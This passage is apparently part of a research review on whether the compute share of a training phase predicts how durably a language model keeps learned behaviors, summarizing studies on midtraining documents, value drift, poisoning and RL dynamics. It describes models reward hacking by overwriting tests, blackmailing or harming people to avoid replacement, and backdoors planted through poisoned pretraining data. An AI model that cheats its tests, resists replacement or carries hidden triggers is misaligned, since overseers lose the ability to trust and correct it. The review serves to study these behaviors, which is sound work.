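Hu and colleagues then gave copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku, different kinds of post-training. RL that rewarded only the format of answers left the effects largely intact. More realistic training, with SFT on conversations or RL for helpful, honest and harmless answers, removed most of the worst behavior, such as overwriting the tests that grade a program. Milder effects sometimes remained. For example, models that had learned that Claude never cheats still cheated less after RL, but not after SFT. The researchers think SFT erased more because it trains on text the model didn't write, while RL trains on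 answers the model already tends to give.

In a further experiment, SFT reduced reward-seeking to very low levels in every model. The researchers then trained the models in a simple RL environment that rewarded cheating. All the models learned to cheat, but those that had trained on documents about Claude cheating showed much more reward-seeking in their reasoning, so SFT had hidden the documents' effect without removing it.

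### Does the share of compute decide a model's values?

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* uses the reward-hacking study to argue that pretraining is a minor influence on a model's values. The group is known for "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems turn against people, and some readers had worried that publishing such stories could help make them come true. It replies that Claude behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like a robot from a film, even though pretraining contains far more text than post-training. It also points out that realistic post-training removed most of the reward hacking, and that documents have more influence when added at the end of training than when scattered through a pretraining corpus.

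The AI Futures Project expected reasoning training to grow from 1–10 percent of compute in 2025 to about half in 2026, and concluded that post-training would matter even more in future. It acknowledged that there is no formal argument that a phase's share of compute equals its share of the model's values, but expected the two to be related.

Claude is evidence against the idea that values follow compute, since pretraining used most of its compute but did not dominate its character. A small phase can evidently have a large influence when it trains the relevant behavior directly. Training that doesn't target a behavior also seems to change it little. In the models from Tice and colleagues, post-training on other kinds of safety left the answers about power-seeking mostly as they were after pretraining. A larger RL phase devoted to mathematics and code might not change those answers much either,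 unless it rewards cheating or the pursuit of power. The AI Futures Project expects that it will, but that claim is about what RL teaches, not how much compute it uses.

The claim that scattered text matters little also needs some qualification. When Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from ordinary web text, the misalignment rate before post-training fell from 45 to 31 percent. After post-training, the difference was still 6 percentage points with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt. This effect is modest, but it comes from text that nobody wrote or arranged to influence the model.

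### Documents about intended values

By 2026, Anthropic was using such documents in its own safety training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants the model to have, and stories about AIs that live up to it. In one test, the model learns that it is about to be replaced and has the chance to blackmail the person responsible. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

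Their explanation is that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of an AI. Claude's safety training was mostly chat, but in the blackmail test it acts as an agent. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that the good behavior it learned in safety training depended partly on the name.

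The improvement lasted through RL in a Haiku-class model. However, the researchers chose RL environments that train harmlessness, so RL pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. This shows that the two kinds of training work well together, but it is a much weaker test of durability than RL on unrelated or conflicting tasks would be.

The amount of text is a poor guide to the size of these effects. Kutasov and colleagues got a clear improvement from 14 million tokens of stories. Tice and colleagues used 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include kindly AIs, which had far less effect than documents about the kinds of dilemma in their test. They suggest that their models, which were smaller, may have struggled to generalize from low-stakes fiction to high-stakes choices.

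Documents can also affect what a model learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with a deliberately trivial example. They first trained one model on documents that explained an assistant's tastes in cheese by a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that explained the same tastes by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both models on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed these tastes, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterward, the first model preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

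They then applied the method to agents that could harm people to avoid being replaced. Training on 41 million tokens of documents about the intended values, then fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Neither step alone reduced the rate nearly as much. With enough fine-tuning on worked reasoning, though, the second model did about as well without the documents as with them. By then both rates were near zero, so the test could no longer show a difference.

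### How easily can later data override the documents?

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 documents that link AI systems with compassion for animals. It scored 77 percent on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, while a model trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40 percent. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning, even though the documents had provided 27 times as many tokens of training on compassion as the answers had.

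Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested models of up to 110 billion parameters on an invented task of assigning crews to trading voyages. In one version, they trained the model on 190 million tokens about a charter with rules for choosing a crew, none of which mention cost. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter later required a crew that wasn't the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. That rate fell to 13 percent when they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which the cheapest crew was chosen even though the charter required another.

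Those 164 examples contained fewer than 100,000 tokens, including the prompts, and the documents contained roughly 2,000 times as many or more. But this ratio overstates the documents' advantage, because the other 98 percent of the fine-tuning examples fit both motives equally well, and every example that did distinguish them favored the cheapest crew. Across different models and amounts of midtraining, up to a billion tokens, Baines and colleagues found that the makeup of the fine-tuning data mattered more than the number of documents. Most of their results come from a single run per setting.

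RL also weakened the effect, even without conflicting examples. In a separate model, the documents raised the rate of following the charter by 34 points after SFT, but by only 8 points after RL in which the model answered without reasoning first.

The version with 164 conflicting examples could still recite the charter's rules, and in conversation it endorsed them about as often as the version without those examples. Models that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew.

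## Can a small phase leave behavior that a larger later phase does not remove?

In the crew-choosing test by Baines and colleagues, 164 late examples outweighed 190 million tokens of earlier documents. It would be equally strong evidence against the compute-share idea if a behavior taught in a small phase remained after a larger one. Few experiments test exactly this. Often the later phase is about as large as the earlier one, or the developer does not disclose its size, so the strength of the evidence depends on the phase sizes in each case.

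### Opinions from supervised fine-tuning

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that models express through two phases of post-training. They started from four base models, Llama 3 at 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 at 4 and 8 billion. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 disputed topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. GPT-4o labeled each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. A model's "value" on a topic is the average probability of each label, and its drift is the change in that probability over a phase. If support for immigration goes from 0.30 to 0.45 during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the drift in support is +0.15.

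The SFT phase used either WildChat, with 255,751 real conversations between people and a chatbot, or Alpaca, with 46,801 synthetic instructions. Both datasets changed the opinions models expressed, though neither is meant to. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutrality of the smaller Llama model's answers by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of the phase. Alpaca raised support by 0.15 and hardly changed neutrality. These shifts match the data, since about 72 percent of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, many of them refusals by GPT-3.5, and 67 percent of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

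This phase used at most 1.6 billion tokens over three passes through WildChat, while both model families had already trained on trillions during pretraining.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on one of two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using 60,908 pairs from each. They compared DPO with PPO, a form of RL that penalizes the model for moving away from its SFT version, and SimPO, which resembles DPO but has no reference model. The opinions from SFT mostly remained. They describe the drift as minimal to none, which is a little too strong. On three topics with UltraFeedback, the largest drift was 0.13 with DPO, 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO.

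SFT on WildChat took about 6,000 updates, and DPO on either preference dataset took about 5,700. Measured by updates, this comparison therefore tests two phases of roughly equal size. SFT on Alpaca took only about 1,100 updates and would have better tested a small phase before a large one, but the plotted results for ordinary preference data start from a WildChat model.

### Preference data that disagree about values

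Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the preference data contained little signal that would shift the models' positions. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same position and differed in length, tone or style. Because DPO trains on the contrast between the two answers, what they share largely cancels out. If both answers support immigration, the update has little effect on the model's support for it.

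For this test, a large Qwen model wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one for and one against the position in question. In one version of the dataset the supporting answer was always preferred, and in the other it was always rejected. The table shows the drift under DPO for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

| Topic | UltraFeedback: support | UltraFeedback: opposition | Supporting answers preferred: support | Opposing answers preferred: opposition |
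|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.07 | +0.06 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| Immigration | +0.02 | +0.10 | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| Climate action | +0.01 | +0.10 | +0.44 | +0.57 |

The new dataset conflicted with the opinions the model had learned in SFT. It had less than a sixth as many pairs as UltraFeedback and took about 890 updates, yet it changed those opinions far more. So the opinions had lasted through the larger UltraFeedback phase because the data in that phase hardly conflicted with them.

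The size of the effect also depended on the model. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same method raised opposition to immigration by only 0.16, although it raised support by 0.56 when the supporting answers were preferred.

PPO and SimPO moved opinions less. With PPO, the Llama model's support for immigration changed by 0.00 in one version and −0.02 in the other. SimPO raised support by 0.15 when the data favored it but raised opposition by only 0.02. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's result to its KL penalty, and show that a weaker penalty allows more drift. They attribute SimPO's result to its target margin, because the training signal fades once the preferred answer is ahead by that margin. The learning rate may also contribute, since it was 20 times as high for DPO as for the other two methods.

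PPO did not always preserve opinions, either. After SFT on Alpaca, it raised opposition to immigration by 0.37, compared with 0.26 for DPO. These figures may be unreliable because the paper prints identical drifts for the Llama and Qwen models in this setting, which is probably a copying error.

### Gemini with and without its later training

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports a similar result for commercial models, though in much less detail. The team trained the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only on Gemini's SFT data, then compared them with the released models, which had also gone through later stages such as RL.

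| Evaluation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| ODCV, a benchmark for agents | How often an agent breaks rules to reach a target |
| Alignment dilemmas | How often the model makes the wrong choice, and how often it seems to recognize a test |
| Safety prompts | Unsafe answers to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless requests that look harmful |
| Reward hacking | How often a coding agent cheats when its task is to make an algorithm run faster |
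| User prompts | Automatic ratings of several behaviors on 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users |

The SFT-only and released versions of Gemini scored about the same across these evaluations, which surprised the team. They concluded that pretraining and SFT together, rather than later stages such as RL, cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. They limited this claim to Gemini and said it may not hold for future versions.

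The Gemini result is evidence against compute share as a predictor of durability only if the RL phase was larger than the SFT phase. Google has not published the size of either, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it was.

Even then, equal scores could have two explanations. RL may have opposed these behaviors without changing them, which would make them durable. Or it may have rewarded other things, such as correct mathematics and working code, without opposing these behaviors. The post does not describe the RL rewards, but *Value Drifts* makes the second explanation plausible, since opinions there also remained stable under training that did not oppose them. One commenter argued that Google's safety RL may be ineffective, and that the tests may miss the properties RL affects.

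The ratings of user prompts are weak evidence of similarity. Google DeepMind says that many of the responses the automatic raters flagged are probably false alarms. If both models trigger false alarms at the same rate, a real difference between them will look smaller than it is.

The comparison also does not show how much of the behavior came from SFT. Another commenter asked for the scores of the pretrained models alone, which the post does not give. If the pretrained models already behaved this way, the result would show that behavior from a very large first phase had lasted, as the data-volume account predicts.

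### Tracing traits to the SFT answers

Google DeepMind's June 2026 follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, partly separates the two phases. It examines three unwanted traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after SFT. The model expresses distress when a user keeps saying it is wrong, doubts that the year is 2026, and resorts to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

The team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and trained separate copies of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them, each with answers from a different source. The model trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro doubted the date and engaged in blackmail. Both behaviors were largely absent when the model was trained on the original Olmo answers, which came from two other companies' models. Answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 gave similar results.

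The base model and the prompts were the same each time, so the answers must have caused the difference. Pretraining had not determined whether the model would show these two traits, and 10,000 examples were enough to do so. Distress, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed from Gemini's to Olmo's, and the source of the answers made little difference. It also depended on the base model, because Gemini 3 Flash showed more distress than Olmo's base model after both were trained on the same Olmo data.

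Some very small subsets of the data had large effects. When the team used Gemini's answers only on the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, date confusion appeared. Replacing Gemini's answers on just those prompts removed it. The 540 prompts where an answer involved role-play had the same effect on blackmail. Using Gemini's answers on just 89 prompts involving refusals, less than 1 percent of the data, also increased blackmail.

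However, deleting the date or role-play prompts had almost no effect if the other prompts kept Gemini's answers. The team suggests that similar examples still teach the trait, either because they contain milder versions of it or because together they imply the same kind of assistant. Many different parts of a small dataset can therefore each be enough to teach a trait, and the trait's share of the examples is a poor guide to how strongly the model will learn it.

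This also makes it harder to count the compute behind a behavior. SFT on another model's answers can pass on behavior that the other model acquired in a much larger training run, but the student's compute total includes only the small final step. Google DeepMind notes that once a teacher model has a behavior, for example from RL, passing it on to later models becomes easier.

### Safety training before helpfulness training

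Neither the Gemini comparison nor the ordinary preference data in *Value Drifts* clearly involved phases that pushed behavior in opposing directions. Plaut (2026) tried to test two opposing phases of nearly equal size in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*.

The test was ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an agent uses simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but carry a hidden risk. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying by how much. A safer agent asks for the amount instead of guessing. A second model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness.

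All four models that Plaut chose to train, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, already acted unsafely on these tasks despite their developers' safety training. Plaut had expected to start with safe models and watch helpfulness training make them unsafe, so the models first needed more safety training. Plaut trained them for safety, using DPO, and then for helpfulness. Other copies went through the two phases in the opposite order or through only one of them. The safety datasets contained 11,073 and 13,380 pairs, depending on which model did the scoring, and the helpfulness datasets contained 10,151 and 12,889. Each training run used pairs from half of the tasks, and Plaut tested the models on the other half.

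The measure of persistence compares three models:

persistence of safety = (safety after both phases − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

Suppose the safety score is 2.6 after safety training alone, 1.4 after helpfulness training alone, and 2.4 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Persistence is then (2.4 − 1.4) / (2.6 − 1.4), or 83 percent. A value of 0 would mean the second phase had completely undone the first. The table gives averages over the four models at two settings of β, which controls how far DPO lets a model move from its starting point.

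| Order of training | What persistence measures | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, then helpfulness | Safety | 84% | 84% |
| Helpfulness, then safety | Helpfulness | 11% | 4% |

Safety training had more influence whether it came first or second, so neither primacy nor recency explains both rows. The difference in the number of pairs, less than 10 percent, is also too small to explain such a large asymmetry.

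How Plaut chose the pairs may explain this result. Each pair had to differ by at least 2 points on the score that the phase was training. By Plaut's description of typical scores, an agent that points out what is missing and offers clear options gets 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, while one that completes the task unsafely gets 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. The safety data could therefore include direct comparisons of these two behaviors, but the helpfulness data usually could not, because their helpfulness scores differ by only 1 point. Asking for details could even be the preferred behavior in a helpfulness pair if the alternative was a complete refusal, which typically scores 0.

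If so, helpfulness training mostly left the safe behavior alone, while safety training directly opposed the usual helpful behavior. Plaut similarly hypothesizes that safety and helpfulness overlap for agents, so a safety-trained model may already be near a good solution for helpfulness.

Plaut also has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was generally weak, which would explain both rows of the table. The four models had less room to improve in helpfulness, where they initially scored between 1.8 and 2.7, than in safety, where they scored between 0.9 and 1.7. DPO's KL-like restraint, which pulls models toward their starting point, is a less likely explanation because it applied in both phases and the safety phase still changed the models a great deal.

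The safe response behind the 84 percent figure was often to ask a question rather than refuse, so the figure is compatible with the sharp loss of refusals after mathematics training in the safety pretraining studies.

### Good traits within a larger RL run

OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) also reports behavior that persists, but it uses the word in a different sense. OpenAI replaced 5 percent of an ordinary RL mixture with conversations that reward traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction, so the desired behavior was trained during the RL phase itself, unlike in OpenAI's midtraining test. A second model started from the same point and used the same compute, all of it on ordinary RL data. OpenAI did not publish the total size of the RL run or how it compares with pretraining.

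The 5 percent had broad effects. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 alignment, safety and health evaluations outside its training data, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. When the trait conversations covered only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health.

One control experiment relevant to compute share used the same conversations and changed only the reward, from beneficial traits to general helpfulness and instruction following. On a representative set of 10 evaluations, the model trained with the new reward did not improve significantly over the ordinary model, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on 7. Both used the same amount of data, so the difference came from what was rewarded.

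None of this measures durability, because the model trained on the trait data alongside the rest of the RL mixture, not before it. The other 95 percent of the mixture did not cancel the effect, but the model never trained for long without trait data, so the mixture worked like continuous replay.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested persistence in two ways. They first prompted the models to act as a bad medical adviser. Average scores on five health and mental health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144 in the ordinary model and from 0.455 to about 0.336 in the trait-trained one. Both models responded about equally well to a prompt that encouraged good medical advice, so the trait-trained model had not become harder to steer in general. This resistance to manipulation is useful, but the test does not show whether later training would remove the trait, because a prompt does not change a model's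 weights.

The other test did involve later training. The researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and measured how far their scores fell.

| Evaluation | Fall without RL | Fall after trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behavior rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

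Trait RL gave little protection on HealthBench, where the fine-tuning attacked the behavior directly, but much more against the spread of bad behavior to other subjects. The comparison model had no RL, however, so the protection might come from RL in general. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and call the evidence preliminary. On OpenAI's blog, they suggest that RL may be a way to entrench a good character in a model. To test that, they would need to repeat the fine-tuning on the model trained with an equal amount of ordinary RL, and to follow trait training with a long phase of RL on unrelated tasks.

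### A fixed number of documents in a growing dataset

If a behavior's share of training mattered most, the amount of data needed to teach it should grow with the rest of the dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this with planted behaviors, which a model shows only when its prompt contains a particular phrase. Security researchers study these behaviors because anyone could plant one by publishing text on the web that ends up in a pretraining dataset.

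Researchers pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the data to teach the models to write nonsense after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's, so their share fell by a factor of more than 20 with little change in the result.

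Model size and dataset size grew together, so larger models might have made up for the dilution by learning more from each poisoned document. Souly and colleagues partly addressed this by training the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of data, and the number of poisoned documents still mattered more than their share. They found the same in fine-tuning, where increasing the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

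The spacing of the planted documents is also evidence of durability. In the 13-billion-parameter run, an average of about a billion tokens of ordinary text separated one planted document from the next, compared with about 48 million in the smallest model's standard run. As with the facts that Chang and colleagues studied, each document's effect must have lasted long enough to add to the next one's. This happened even across the longer gaps, so the effect evidently faded slowly.

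The likely reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the phrase, so training on it does little to change how the model responds to the phrase. The specialized features in the theory by Feng and colleagues are protected in the same way. Most behaviors that developers care about are less protected. A model's opinions on immigration, or its tendency to refuse requests, come up in many contexts, and other data may contain examples that oppose them. Share of compute could matter much more for these behaviors, because a larger dataset would contain more opposing examples.

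Souly and colleagues also tested something close to a small phase followed by a larger one. They resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it, in at most a few hundred updates, to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. They then trained it on ordinary text for at least 1,700 updates. The behavior weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how the planted text had been mixed with ordinary text, even though the success rate had been close to 100 percent in every case before the ordinary training began. Because they compared only three mixtures, the researchers draw no conclusion about which kind makes the behavior last longest.

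This supports a moderate version of the recency account, in which a larger later phase weakens a behavior, but much more slowly than the phase's size would suggest.

### Planted behavior after post-training

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested whether planted behaviors survive post-training, which Souly and colleagues did not test. Zhang and Rando's team used smaller models, with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which taught one of four behaviors, and then trained it with SFT and DPO on ordinary helpfulness and safety data.

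| Planted behavior | Needs a special phrase? | Survived SFT and DPO? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing nonsense | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating the contents of the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Favoring a product or a false fact | No | Yes |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect |

Safety training directly opposes only the last of these behaviors, since its examples show the model how to respond to harmful requests. Those examples largely did not cover the others. The bias toward certain products and false facts is the most informative of the behaviors that lasted, because no special phrase kept it separate from normal use. It presumably lasted because conversations about other things rarely required the model to compare those products or facts.

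At 0.1 percent of pretraining, the planted text came to 100 million tokens, which may well have been more than the models saw in post-training. So the main experiment does not show behavior from a small amount of data surviving training on a larger amount. Another experiment comes closer, because the planted habit of writing nonsense survived post-training even when the planted text made up only 0.001 percent of pretraining, or about a million tokens. The post-training data included many thousands of conversations and almost certainly contained more text than that.

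The planted training in the last row failed, but it left some trace. When the prompt contained the phrase, the models often became incoherent instead of giving a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models were too weak to learn the full behavior because the models had trained on only about 5 percent of the usual data. Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that safety training failed to remove conditional behaviors they had planted by fine-tuning finished base models. They planted those behaviors in a concentrated phase just before the safety training, whereas Zhang and colleagues scattered theirs throughout pretraining, so the studies differ in timing and concentration as well as in the models' ability.

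## What predicts durability better than compute share?

Compute share doesn't measure what later training rewards or how much that training changes the model's outputs. The planted behaviors that survived post-training suggest that both matter. Researchers have proposed several predictors that account for some of this: how far later training moves the model, how much pressure it puts on a particular behavior, how much old and new tasks overlap inside the network, and how deeply the model was changed to produce the behavior.

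### How far the outputs move

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that forgetting depends on how much fine-tuning changes a model's outputs. The paper measures this change as the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task's prompts, so the measurement needs no data from old tasks.

"RL's Razor" reports experiments that used SFT and RL to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. It compares the best tradeoffs each method reached, across many settings, between performance on the new task and scores on older benchmarks. As performance on the new task improved, RL left the older scores nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

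Finding a predictor required many complete training runs, so the researchers used a small image network. It first learned to recognize digits and clothing, then trained only on digits. In the digit task, any even digit was a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many different sets of answers were equally good. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained (R²).

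| What changed during fine-tuning | R² |
|---|---|
| Outputs, by KL divergence from the original model to the new one | 0.96 |
| Outputs, by KL divergence in the opposite direction | 0.93 |
| Internal activity | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Weights, by three measures of distance | 0.34 to 0.58 |

The distance the weights move, which the first section used as one measure of a phase's size, was a much poorer predictor than the distance the outputs move. In the language models, KL divergence had an R² of 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute part of the unexplained variance to noisy measurements.

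They also tested whether the relationship was causal. For the digit task, they could calculate which correct answers were closest to the original network's outputs. SFT on those answers caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained network matched RL's tradeoff between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. In this small network, forgetting depended more on which outputs the model learned than on whether it was trained with SFT or RL.

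### Why RL tends to make smaller changes

Suppose the network, given an image of a 4, assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "4", 0.2 to "8" and 0.2 to "9". Both even digits earn the reward. Keeping only the rewarded samples changes the probabilities to 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22, the lowest possible for a distribution that is always correct. SFT with the label "8" every time would be just as correct, but the KL divergence would be ln(1/0.2), or 1.61.

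RL behaves much like the first case because it reweights answers the model already gives. Unlike SFT, it trains on the model's own current outputs, which makes it on-policy, and it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two features separately and found that on-policy methods forgot less whether or not they used wrong answers.

The paper's proof that RL finds the closest solution assumes that any blend of two possible models is also a possible model, which is not true of neural networks. The proof also defines closeness by the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting.

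*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion about on-policy data with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. In one comparison, SFT on general-knowledge questions raised the target score by 11.1 points but lowered the average on other tasks, including two safety tests, by 38.5 points. RL raised the target score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks. Removing RL's explicit KL penalty usually made little difference.

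They also found that the model's own outputs have to be recent to limit forgetting. SFT on correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of it.

SFT does not always do worse than RL. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, two models were trained on answers from a large Qwen model. The Gemma model forgot much more broadly than the Qwen model, whose own outputs were presumably closer to those answers. The Qwen model also beat the RL models on a set of hard science questions outside its training data.

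### Does the KL rule hold up?

Results since then are mixed. *GFT* (2026) supports the rule: SFT on mathematics produced the largest KL divergence and the most forgetting, while RL produced little of either. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on two datasets of new facts. Forgetting increased with KL divergence on one dataset, but often decreased as KL divergence increased on the other. Each correlation used only six trained models, so neither result is precise. Chen and colleagues also report that the relationship did not always hold in their experiments.

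Two models can also forget different amounts even when their outputs change by about the same amount. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared an SFT model with a model distilled on its own outputs. They had almost identical scores on a different measure of output change (0.01093 and 0.01092), but the SFT model kept 83 percent of its earlier performance and the distilled model kept 95 percent.

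Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that new-task prompts are the wrong place to measure the change. A model can change little on navigation puzzles and a great deal on medical questions. They prove that

loss of average reward on the old task ≤ B × √(H × K / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and K is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and answers have 100 tokens, a K of 0.0002 guarantees a loss of at most 10 percentage points. A K of 0.02 allows a loss of 100 points, so the guarantee is useful only for very small changes.

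The study used a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, trained in sequence on five recent tasks, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. GRPO and GSPO in the table are common forms of RL.

| Method | Average accuracy right after learning each task | Average accuracy after all five |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on new-task prompts | 58.7% | 52.2% |
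| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| RL with protected weights | 69.7% | 67.3% |

RL caused less forgetting than SFT, but still a good deal. The KL penalty seems to have helped this model, but it did not help consistently across three model sizes. The method in the last row discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. Protecting a random set of weights instead gave a final accuracy of only 56.2 percent, so it mattered which weights moved.

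KL divergence on old tasks is not a conclusive predictor of durability either. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) measured it for a Qwen model trained on science questions. The RL model had a higher KL divergence than the SFT model but kept more of its earlier abilities. It also kept about 68 percent of the attention heads (small components that pass information between tokens) that the original model had relied on for the science task, compared with 52 percent for SFT. The paper tested only one model this way, and the RL run started from the SFT model, so it was not a clean comparison of the two methods.

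KL divergence on the new task is a useful guide to how much damage a phase does overall, and a better one than the phase's size. But it is a single number for the whole phase, so it can't be used to predict which behaviors will disappear.

### How later training acts on one behavior

Geodesic published a toy model of RL in 2026 that follows individual behaviors. A policy chooses among a few options, each with a logit, a score that is converted into a probability. Raising an option's logit makes it more likely relative to the others. On average, one RL update is

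change in logit = learning rate × probability × advantage

where the advantage is the option's reward minus the current average reward. Take three options and a learning rate of 1. The average reward is 0.5.

| Option | Probability | Reward | Advantage | First change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.15 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.10 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

A and B both always earn the full reward, but A gains more probability because the policy samples it more often, which makes A even more likely at the next step. With very small steps, by the time C has fallen to 1 percent, A has reached about 82 percent. B rises at first but ends at about 17 percent, lower than it began.

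An early phase can have lasting influence this way. If it makes a trait common, and later RL rewards that trait and its alternatives equally, RL can entrench the trait. Geodesic applies the same reasoning to motives. A model might write good code because it wants to help or because it wants a high score. If the two motives produce the same code during training and lead to different behavior only in new situations, they earn the same reward, and RL strengthens whichever was stronger at the start.

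A higher reward changes the outcome. Suppose a model can solve 80 percent of its coding problems properly, while cheating always passes the tests. The average reward is 0.8 for proper work and 1 for cheating. If the model starts with proper work at 48 percent, cheating at 2 percent and failure at 50 percent, its overall average reward is 0.404, and the first changes are +0.190 for proper work and +0.012 for cheating. Proper work gains more at first because it is much more common.

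Proper work loses its advantage as failures disappear. With proper work at 98 percent and cheating at 2, the average reward is 0.804. Proper work now earns slightly less than that, so its change is −0.004 and cheating's is +0.004. Cheating grows slowly at first and then faster. With small steps, it reaches 50 percent after about 142 units of training, where a unit is one step at a learning rate of 1. If cheating starts this stage at 0.2 percent instead, reaching 50 percent takes about 1,280 units.

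A good starting point therefore delays cheating but does not prevent it. The amount of later training matters because a short phase might end before cheating takes over, but this is true only because the reward favors cheating. If cheating and the original behavior earned equal reward, more RL would strengthen the original behavior.

Real RL estimates the average update from a limited sample. An option with a 2 percent probability appears in only about 15 percent of groups of eight answers. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches, some runs sampled the cheating option early by chance and then learned it, even though exact updates from the same starting points led to proper work. Two runs from the same checkpoint can therefore end up behaving differently.

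### An experiment with competing policies

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved both claims for exact, continuous updates: the options with the highest reward eventually take over, and among equally rewarded options, the more likely one keeps gaining. They then looked for the same pattern in language models.

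In one experiment, SFT taught a one-billion-parameter Gemma model two ways of answering, named Alice and Bob. Each question was labeled A or B. Alice answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and Bob did the opposite. After SFT, the model acted as each about half the time. RL on 480 questions labeled A then made it act as Alice almost always. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40 to 63 percent, and accuracy on B questions fell from 40 percent to zero. The questions were the same apart from the label, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them.

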